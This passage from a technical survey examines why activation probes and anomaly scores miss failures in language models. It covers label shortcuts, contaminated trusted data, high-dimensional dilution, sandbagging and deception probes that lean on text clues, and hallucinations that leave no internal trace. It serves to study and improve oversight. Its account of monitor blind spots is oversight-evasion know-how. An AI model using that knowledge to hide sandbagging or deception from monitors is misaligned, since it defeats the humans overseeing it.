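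The difference between a linear probe's detection rate and its false alarm rate may be too small to be useful. Suppose there are ten features instead of two, all combinations are equally common, and a run fails when an even number of the features are −1. The best linear probe with a single threshold catches 50% of the failures at a false alarm rate of 25.4%, a difference of 24.6 percentage points. With 100 features, the largest possible difference for such a probe is 8 points. TV is 1 in both cases, and a program that multiplies the features together classifies every run correctly.

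The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a good direction. Logistic regression returns zero in all these examples. An engineer could try many random directions, but Fraiman and colleagues note that the number needed for a reliable result is still an open question in many applications. For normally distributed vectors with $d$ entries, they prove in their 2022 paper that $(d^2+d)/2$ suitably chosen lines are enough to reveal any difference. For 4,096 entries, that is about 8.4 million lines.

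### Coverage ends with the label

A probe trained by logistic regression may miss failures that nobody has labelled, because training chooses the direction that best separates the labelled failures from the sound runs. Suppose the labelled failures raise the first entry of the activation vector $h$ by 2, and the entries otherwise vary independently. Training then puts all the weight on the first entry. If a new class of failure raises only the second entry by 2, its scores have the same distribution as those of sound runs. A probe trained on examples of both classes would have used both entries.

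Some failures that the probe's training labels don't cover may still change its score, but this isn't guaranteed. Labels such as "deceptive" pose a further difficulty because the model's own beliefs affect what a probe can find.

A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies its label. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a shortcut in RAGTruth, a popular dataset of hallucinations. The dataset has three tasks, and human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's responses when the task was turning structured data into prose, 52% when it was answering questions and 46% when it was summarizing documents.

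Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every response to the structured-data task and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and other internal quantities, and 0.70 for a trained classifier on hidden states. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations, so any detector that reads them could use the same shortcut.

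Such shortcuts disappear on new data. A logistic regression probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Every other method tested also dropped to near chance outside its training data. An engineer who relied on the 0.80 would have overestimated how well the probe detects even hallucinations, the failure it was trained to detect.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. The probes then ranked most pairs in the wrong order, but reversing their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. By the earlier formula, TV is therefore at least 0.55, so the vectors still differed greatly and the low AUROC doesn't indicate an information gap.

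### Usable information

These cases call for a measure of how much a given type of readout can extract from a vector. Mutual information doesn't provide this, because it assumes unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor $f$ receives the measured quantity $X$ and returns a probability for each outcome $F$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach:

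$$H_{\mathcal V}(F\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](F)\bigr].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the amount by which access to $X$ reduces that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to F)=H_{\mathcal V}(F\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(F\mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

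In the lamp example, half the runs fail, so a predictor without access to the features has a loss of 1 bit. The usable information depends on the permitted readout:

| Permitted readout | Usable information about the failure |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 bits |
| Any linear score with one threshold and a probability for each side | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic regression that also receives the product $x_1x_2$ | 1 bit |

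The 0.31 comes from the threshold on $x_1+x_2$. A quarter of the runs lie above it, and all of them fail. The other three quarters fail with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty per run. The average loss is $0.75\times0.92=0.69$ bits, or 0.31 less than before.

Computing the product raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 to 1 bit, although the mutual information was already 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. Similarly, a probe may succeed at one layer of a model and fail at another even when both vectors contain the evidence, because the layers in between have computed something like the product.

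Usable information is much easier to measure than total variation distance (TV). Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound depends on the vectors' norms, not their number of dimensions. An estimate near zero shows that the tested family of predictors won't work, but a larger family might.

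### Subtracting the model's confidence

A probe might also extract information that is available more easily elsewhere. For example, an error is likely when the model gives even its most likely next token a low probability. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a linear probe adds to error prediction based on that probability.

The target was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Carmichael first predicted each token's loss from the model's top probability and the length of the hidden vector. The probe then learned to recognize tokens whose loss was higher than predicted.

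To score the probe, Carmichael used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together once the effect of others has been subtracted. With a single control $z$, the partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} .$$

Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss, and confidence correlates at −0.6 with the score and −0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between score and loss, controlling for confidence, is then $0.08/0.57$, or 0.14, so most of the probe's apparent success comes from tracking confidence. Carmichael computed partial correlations on ranks, controlling for the top probability and the vector length together.

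On the smallest GPT-2 model, these controls reduced the correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of GPT-2's output probabilities, the correlation fell to 0.211. So part of what had looked like internal evidence came from the shape of the output distribution, which a monitor can measure without a probe.

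For a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer and subtracted its predictions as well. At the best layer of GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained. The middle layers therefore contained some evidence that this network could not recover from the last layer. A different readout might have recovered it, so the last layer had not necessarily lost the information.

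The amount that survives differs between models. Pythia is a family of models that researchers trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure, which makes it suitable for comparing designs. These are five of the nine models tested:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Correlation left after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
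| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

All three models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored near 0.10, including a second 1.4B model trained on deduplicated text. The other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael considers scores up to 0.15 too weak to count, because random and badly trained probes can score about that high.

Saved copies from earlier in training show that the 1.4B model once had the signal, with a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps. The correlation fell below 0.15 in both the 1.4B and 1B models at around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and finished at 0.106. The 1.4B model was still better at predicting text, so a developer who tracked only predictive performance would have missed the loss of signal. Training can also change what an existing probe measures, because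 the effects of individual features often shift in later training, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *a necessity check for linear safety probes*.

The title overstates what the experiments establish. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell which of the two matters, or whether some related design choice does. The training procedure matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden vector length, but their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

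The low correlations don't prove that the activation vector lacks the information. On the 1.4B model, probes with a hidden layer did slightly better than a linear probe on the same test data (0.172 compared with 0.129). They didn't reach the range of the other models, but a larger probe might. No monitor of the vector could reach a perfect correlation for this target, because the loss depends on the next token of the article, which the model has not yet received.

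The surviving signal had little practical benefit. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, then let the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. On GPT-2, the probe alone caught 14.9% of the errors, but a random ranking would have caught 13.0%. On three question-answering tasks, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors in seven of nine model-task combinations. Carmichael didn't calculate a random baseline for these tasks, so chance could account for much of that result.

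Per-token loss also measures only how predictable each token is, so it can be high on a true sentence with a surprising word and low on a false sentence. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 for the three models tested. Carmichael leaves open whether signals for refusals, deception or tool use disappear in the same models.

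### What activations add to the transcript

A monitor could read the transcript of a run instead of its activations. For a model with fixed weights, the activations $a$ are a function of the text, so

$$I(F;\text{text},a)=I(F;\text{text}).$$

Anyone with the full text and the weights can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. In theory, the activations therefore add no information, but they make some of it easier to read. A fact about the run that a text classifier would need a lot of computation to work out may appear in the activations as a simple direction. If a text monitor lacks the weights or part of the prompt, the activations also contain information it can't access.

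The equation fails when something other than the text alters the computation. Oldfield and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a fixed random vector to a model's residual stream in some runs and subtracting it in others. The text didn't show whether the vector had been added or subtracted, but a monitor of the internal states learned to identify which. A fault in the serving software that corrupts activations could leave similar evidence in the internal states.

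For ordinary failures, several experiments suggest that probes depend heavily on clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The paper also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 when the evidence was left in.

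The score of 0.51 is close to chance, but a detector's failure doesn't prove that the activations lack the information it needs. If the system prompt contains an instruction to sandbag, later hidden vectors can still carry traces of it even when the monitor no longer reads the instruction itself. The result does show that a probe that scores very well in an ordinary test may have learned to recognize the instruction rather than the behaviour.

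Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with text classifiers in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had DeepSeek-14B analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws, then recorded its activations as it reread its reasoning. Probes predicted whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. Text classifiers on the same passages did about as well, and the confidence intervals for the differences all included zero. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers was also no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's analyses.

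This test favoured the text classifiers, because Li and colleagues had assigned the labels by applying fixed rules to the written reasoning, so the text contained everything needed to reproduce them. The same study found some evidence that one probe direction did more than record what the model had read. When the researchers held activations constant along the direction for identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. When they did the same with random directions, it changed in between 5 and 11. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

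The replay experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, described earlier, had a harder target because the transcript shows the hint or injected instruction and the model's answer, but not what the model would have answered otherwise. For the hints, AUROCs across four models were 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations. Among the altered runs, they were 0.95 to 0.97 when the same conversation was put into a single message and 0.87 to 0.91 when it was paraphrased.

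The advantage was small but fairly consistent. Oldfield and colleagues made 24 comparisons with altered runs and with a simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer, and the confidence interval lay entirely above zero in 21 of them. The original activations helped more in the paraphrase cases, where the model's answer without the hint depended on the exact wording. The confidence measure was much less reliable in those cases, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the others. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know what in the original activations accounts for the benefit.

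The experiment shows that most of the predictive evidence is still present when a transcript is replayed through the model. A developer who stored only transcripts could therefore run a useful activation monitor later, provided the original model was still available. The experiment doesn't compare activations with text alone, because the altered runs went through the same model.

On a sceptical reading of these results, today's probes are mostly text classifiers that need little compute. They do well when the text contains clues to the failure and badly otherwise, although failures without such clues are the main reason for wanting access to internal activity. Earlier work that Oldfield and colleagues cite supports this reading, as it found no consistent improvement from activations over text-only methods. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that even where activations do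 help, a gain between two particular monitors is evidence only of predictive value, and doesn't show that the better one has reached a privileged internal state.

On the favourable reading, the theory predicts a near tie when the text contains the answer and the text classifier is good enough to extract it. The probe reaches the same result with far less computation, because the model has already done most of it. The probe should outperform the classifier when the text is hard to interpret, and the paraphrase cases fit that prediction.

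The evidence so far supports the sceptical reading for failures with obvious clues in the text. It is weaker for failures without such clues, because the probes that did badly there were linear and the original activations gave a modest benefit. The comparison may also change as models put less of their reasoning into words. Some of the models in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reason in hidden vectors, so by default they show only the answer. A text monitor could in principle work out the missing steps from the prompt and the weights, but only by repeating the model's computation.

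## Checking an activation anomaly score

Unlike a probe, an activation anomaly score doesn't need labelled examples of failures. It flags activations that differ from those in runs the developer trusts. Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault. In the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a robber swaps it for a fake, the cameras show the same picture for a different reason. The method aims to flag a familiar output that has an unfamiliar cause inside the model.

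ARC distinguishes mechanistic anomaly detection from ordinary outlier detection, because a model can process a strange input in its normal way or a normal input in a strange way. But ARC says it has no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour. The simplest working detectors measure how unusual the activations are instead of explaining the behaviour, and this causes most of their gaps.

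### Distance from normal runs

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .$$

Here $h$ is the new run's hidden vector and $\mu$ is the average vector over the trusted runs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each entry varies across those runs and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the usual variance in that direction.

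Suppose vectors have two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the entries is 0.99. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 14.1, because trusted runs almost never have entries with opposite signs. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that if the trusted vectors follow a normal distribution, ranking runs by this distance also ranks them by how improbable they are.

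A full covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million different numbers. If it is estimated from only 200 trusted runs, it has no inverse, because 200 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions. Engineers therefore often simplify the matrix. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that measures each entry's deviation in standard deviations and averages the results. This ignores correlations, so $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ would get the same score. Setting the detector's threshold requires no examples of failures, only a choice of what share of trusted runs it may flag. That share fixes the false alarm rate on similar runs, but the detection rate remains unknown.

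### What the score treats as normal

Failures in the trusted data make later failures of the same kind look normal. Suppose a failure shifts the activations by $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction, and a share $c$ of the trusted runs are failures of this kind. They pull the trusted mean toward themselves and increase the variance along that direction. The squared distance from the trusted mean to an average failing run is then

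$$\frac{(1-c)^2\delta^2}{1+c(1-c)\delta^2}\;<\;\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If 5% of the trusted runs are failures, this value stays below 19 no matter how large the shift is. If half are failures, failing and sound runs lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides, so the score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The vectors from failing and sound runs still differ, so this is a readout gap.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested the effect of contaminated trusted data on an image classifier with a hidden trigger. The detector compares runs by how they respond to small changes in the model's weights. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted images had almost no effect. The main concern for a developer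 is therefore trusted runs that contain the same failure the detector is meant to catch, which is hard to check if nobody has noticed that failure.

Clean trusted data don't help detect a failure that the model's normal processing produces. Suppose a booking assistant reads "3/4" as 3 April, and all its trusted runs come from Britain, where that is correct. An American user sends the same message and means 4 March. The identical-inputs proof shows that no anomaly score can detect this mistake. If the message also contains an American address, the score may rise, but it would rise about as much for an American who writes "3/3", which the assistant books correctly. False associations learned in training can also cause errors through normal processing.

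A third gap appears when engineers simplify the calculation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests a version that measures distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which trusted runs vary most. A change confined to the discarded directions does not affect that score.

The directions a score discards can be the most informative. Suppose trusted runs have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A run that deviates by 1 along the second direction is ten standard deviations from normal, which adds 100 to the full squared distance but nothing to a score that keeps only the first direction. This omission is a readout gap if the system stores the whole vector.

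An anomaly score can also miss evidence of a failure if it leaves out layers. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) showed up mostly in early layers and backdoors in late ones. A score that used only the late layers would have missed much of the evidence of jailbreaks.

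### One unusual direction among thousands

Even with perfect trusted data and no truncation, the distance can miss a large, consistent difference. Suppose the hidden vectors of sound runs have 4,096 independent standard normal entries, and those of failing runs have the same distribution shifted by 5 along one direction.

A probe that knows the direction gives sound runs an average score of 0 and failing runs an average of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random failing score and a random sound score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the AUROC is

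$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.9998 .$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 4,096 entries. For sound runs, this sum averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times4096}$, or about 90. The shift adds $5^2=25$ on average. The difference between a failing and a sound run has a standard deviation of about 128, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{128}\right)\approx0.58 .$$

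| | Probe along the right direction | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average for sound runs | 0 | 4,096 |
| Average for failing runs | 5 | 4,121 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | About 90 |
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.58 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 99.6% | About 2% |

This is a nearly complete readout gap. TV between the two sets of vectors is 0.99, so the vectors contain enough information to tell the sets apart, but random variation in the other 4,095 directions obscures the shift when the distance is computed. More trusted runs wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the engineer knows the mean and covariance exactly. The same shift would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if the vectors had 64 entries instead of 4,096. With 4,096 entries, the shift would have to be about 13 for the AUROC to reach 0.9.

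Real failures may shift many directions at once, in which case the distance does better. But there is evidence that irrelevant directions make detection worse in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had to recognize pictures unlike those in their training data. They first computed the Mahalanobis distance from all the features in the network's last hidden layer. Keeping only the most relevant directions, which they found using the unusual pictures themselves, raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

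The relevant directions differed for each set of unusual pictures. Choosing directions to detect one set made the score worse at detecting others. An engineer with no examples of the failure therefore can't know which directions to keep.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to reduce the number of directions without using such examples. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden vector with a few active features from a large collection. Similar inputs tend to share a small set of active features, so their detector scores a new run only on the features that matter for inputs like it, about 1–2% of the total. It came close to the best possible performance when the researchers calibrated it with a small amount (1%) of unusual data, though this gives up part of the advantage of needing no examples.

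### Models with a built-in quirk

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the most direct test of these scores on language models in the same study that tried the truncated distance. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one character and by a faulty rule when it named another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced this design, with characters called Alice and Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36.

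The trusted data were Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data came from the hardest quarter and included both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. A good detector had to accept Alice's answers to harder questions as normal and still flag Bob's.

The researchers computed scores from several kinds of features. Some detectors read the residual stream directly or after a sparse autoencoder. Others estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer. "Online" detectors learned only from trusted runs, while "offline" detectors also received the test runs, without labels. The table gives the mean AUROC across tasks for detectors that read the residual stream:

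| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best offline method | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance (online) | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The best offline method, called quantum entropy, rescales the test vectors by the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to directions in which they vary unusually much. In the high-dimensional example, if half the test runs are failures, the variance is 7.25 along the shifted direction and 1 in every other direction, so a detector with enough test runs can find the shift. However, this requires that enough failures have already occurred, whereas an online detector has to catch the first one.

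The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the mean AUROCs across all the detectors for seven of the ten:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
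| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detectors scored low on Llama's hemisphere, implication and science tasks because the model hadn't learned to answer differently for the two characters, which left little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, where the best detectors reached only 0.581 and 0.741. The population data were badly unbalanced. Every easy question for Alice had the answer "true", and none of her hard questions did, so normal test runs may have looked unusual too. Mistral's detectors did well on the same task, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

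The original test was too easy because every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could flag any prompt without that name. The researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and used different names in the trusted and test data. After this change, detection with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral stayed the same or got worse, often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

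Trying more detectors of the same type didn't help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on nearby trusted runs, and at 0.99 with those of one that counts new autoencoder features. The detectors based on attention head contributions were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. They were worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed.

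Even on questions where Bob's faulty rule gives the right answer, the best offline method separated Bob from Alice with an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 when their answers differed. This is a success for ARC's purpose, since the detector picks up an unusual way of reaching an answer, but in a monitor for wrong answers these detections would be false alarms.

### Detectors from 2026

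The detector by Lyons Keenan and colleagues comes closer to ARC's idea of a reason. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the model's loss on its own answer to the new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the new input uses the same mechanism as the trusted ones, these losses should rise and fall together, so the detector flags the input when their correlation is low.

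One test used a small model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to respond with an insult whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new detector had 0.982. The biography is part of the prompt, so by the injectivity theorem the final vector almost surely differs between runs with a software engineer's biography and runs without one. The Mahalanobis distance's poor result is therefore a readout gap.

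The new detector took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based scores, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor flags. This setup can't catch a failure that the faster monitor misses. They also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task, but their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result is hard to compare with EleutherAI's.

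Another way to define normal behaviour is to use a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then flags prompts on which the two models still differ.

Anomaly scores can also supplement a trained classifier. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance with guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe conversations. In one guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and the distance worked best on datasets that lay clearly off that line. This suggests using the classifier for known kinds of harm and the distance for conversations unlike any in the training data. Neither is well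 suited to detecting a new failure that looks like a familiar safe conversation.

### Unusual and wrong are different properties

Anomaly scores can detect failures for which no examples exist, which is useful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, new attacks and categories of harm keep appearing. The layerwise fingerprint score detected jailbreaks although its builders gave it only 200 clean examples and no information about jailbreaks. On the largest model tested, it nearly matched a detector trained on labelled attacks.

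The main objection is that how unusual a run is doesn't always show whether it is wrong. The Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of the rescaled deviation, so it cannot distinguish a harmful deviation from a harmless one of the same length. In the high-dimensional example, suppose some users start writing about a new topic, which shifts their sound runs by 5 in a different direction from the failing runs. The two groups then have exactly the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC between them is 0.5. This holds for any shift that is the same size in both groups, even one large enough to make both stand out clearly from the trusted runs.

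*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on a network's internal features were better than confidence scores at identifying unusual medical images, but worse at identifying the images the network got wrong.

A more accurate description of normal runs doesn't necessarily help either. The best possible score is the ratio $p_1(h)/p_0(h)$, where $p_0(h)$ and $p_1(h)$ are the probability densities of sound and failing runs at $h$, but an anomaly score uses only $p_0$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number whose mean is 0 in normal data and 2 in unusual data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A detector with a perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the detector wrongly places the normal mean far below 0, it flags only high values, and its AUROC rises to 0.92. The wrong model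 does better because its mean happens to be shifted away from the unusual data, and the direction of that shift can't be chosen from the normal data alone.

Learning theorists have studied when normal examples alone are enough for out-of-distribution detection, the task of detecting inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, though they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which extra assumptions make the task learnable in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They call the task learnable if an algorithm that receives only normal examples can get as close as desired to the best achievable error for every pair of distributions that the assumptions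 allow.

If normal and unusual runs can have the same activations, no detector is perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the task may not be learnable even if the two sets of activations never overlap. Any finite set of normal examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of normal and unusual distributions, and which of the remaining vectors are normal depends on the pair.

The task becomes learnable if every unusual vector is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every normal one. The detector can then use the rule of accepting a new run only if its vector is within $\tau$ of a trusted run's vector. With this rule, it never misses an unusual run, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the number of trusted runs grows. The task is also learnable if normal and unusual vectors don't overlap and the probability density of at least one kind changes smoothly, within a known limit.

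These results are encouraging in principle, but they can require an enormous number of trusted runs. Suppose sound runs evenly fill a ball in 20 dimensions and $\tau$ is half its radius. The region within $\tau$ of one trusted run has at most $1/2^{20}$ of the ball's volume, so covering the ball takes more than a million trusted runs. In 100 dimensions it takes more than $10^{30}$. Real activations may vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, which would reduce the number. The engineer also has to know $\tau$, and trusted runs alone can't show how close an unseen failure will lie to them.

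## Failures that the model does not register as failures

Probes for lies or deception are meant to detect a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it writes. A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it without this mismatch.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. There are four possible cases:

| | The model represents Canberra as the capital | The model represents Sydney as the capital |
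|---|---|---|
| It answers "Canberra" | Honest and correct | A lie that happens to be true |
| It answers "Sydney" | A lie | An honest mistake |

A perfect lie detector flags lies but not honest mistakes, and researchers generally intend this. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, defines lie detection as deciding whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) don't expect a detector to catch a mistake about an event that the model's training data doesn't cover.

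Test sets follow the same definition. In a case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Even a perfect score on such a test is no evidence that the detector would catch honest mistakes.

### The argument for a gap

The argument that these probes have a coverage gap rests on three premises:

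1. The probe's score depends only on whether the model's statement matches what it represents as true, or whether its action matches what it represents as good.
2. In every failing run, the model represents the false statement as true or the harmful action as good.
3. In the sound runs, the statement or action also matches what the model represents.

If all three premises hold, the scores have the same distribution in failing and sound runs, so no threshold can separate them. This establishes a readout gap but not an information gap, which would also require the rest of the hidden vector to have the same distribution in both kinds of run.

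We can meet the condition on sound runs by comparing failures with ordinary honest answers. We need experiments to find out whether real probes detect only a mismatch, and whether failing models represent falsehood as truth or harm as good.

### False beliefs

A model's internal activity may contain no sign that a belief is false. Suppose a model learns birth years from one reference book, and the printer has replaced a random 1% of the years with others drawn from the same distribution. The model's weights depend only on the printed years, and nothing about a printed year shows whether it is wrong. Whatever the activations are, the answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so no monitor can do better than chance. Training the monitor on known misprints wouldn't help it find the others.

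Real training text often states a fact many times, and the correct statements may leave a trace in the model even when it gives a wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors can tell such wrong answers from correct ones in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

One paper divides false answers into two classes. An associated hallucination relies on an association learned in training. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably making this kind of error, since the two names often occur together in its training text. An unassociated hallucination has no such basis, as when the model says that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, was born in Portland. These examples are only illustrations, and the 12,293 test questions were about people's parents, spouses and birth dates.

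To classify a false answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A false answer counted as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

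Detectors then had to tell each class of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector used | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden vectors at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The person's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

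Mistral's results were similar. Training the models to refuse questions they would get wrong showed the same pattern. When trained and tested on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions, compared with only 33% when trained and tested on associated ones. The version trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it barely distinguished associated hallucinations from correct answers.

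Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. The overlap they found is large but incomplete, so the information gap is only partial. By the earlier formula, an AUROC of 0.69 implies a TV of at least $1-\sqrt{2\times0.31}$, or 0.21. At one threshold, a detector caught 60.1% of associated hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 32.1%, which raises the bound to 0.28, subject to sampling error. Each probe had only 2,000 training examples, so more data might improve the results.

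The high scores for unassociated hallucinations also call for caution, because much of the probes' success may come from recognizing obscure people. A predictor that uses only a person's page views, and none of the model's internals, scores 0.87.

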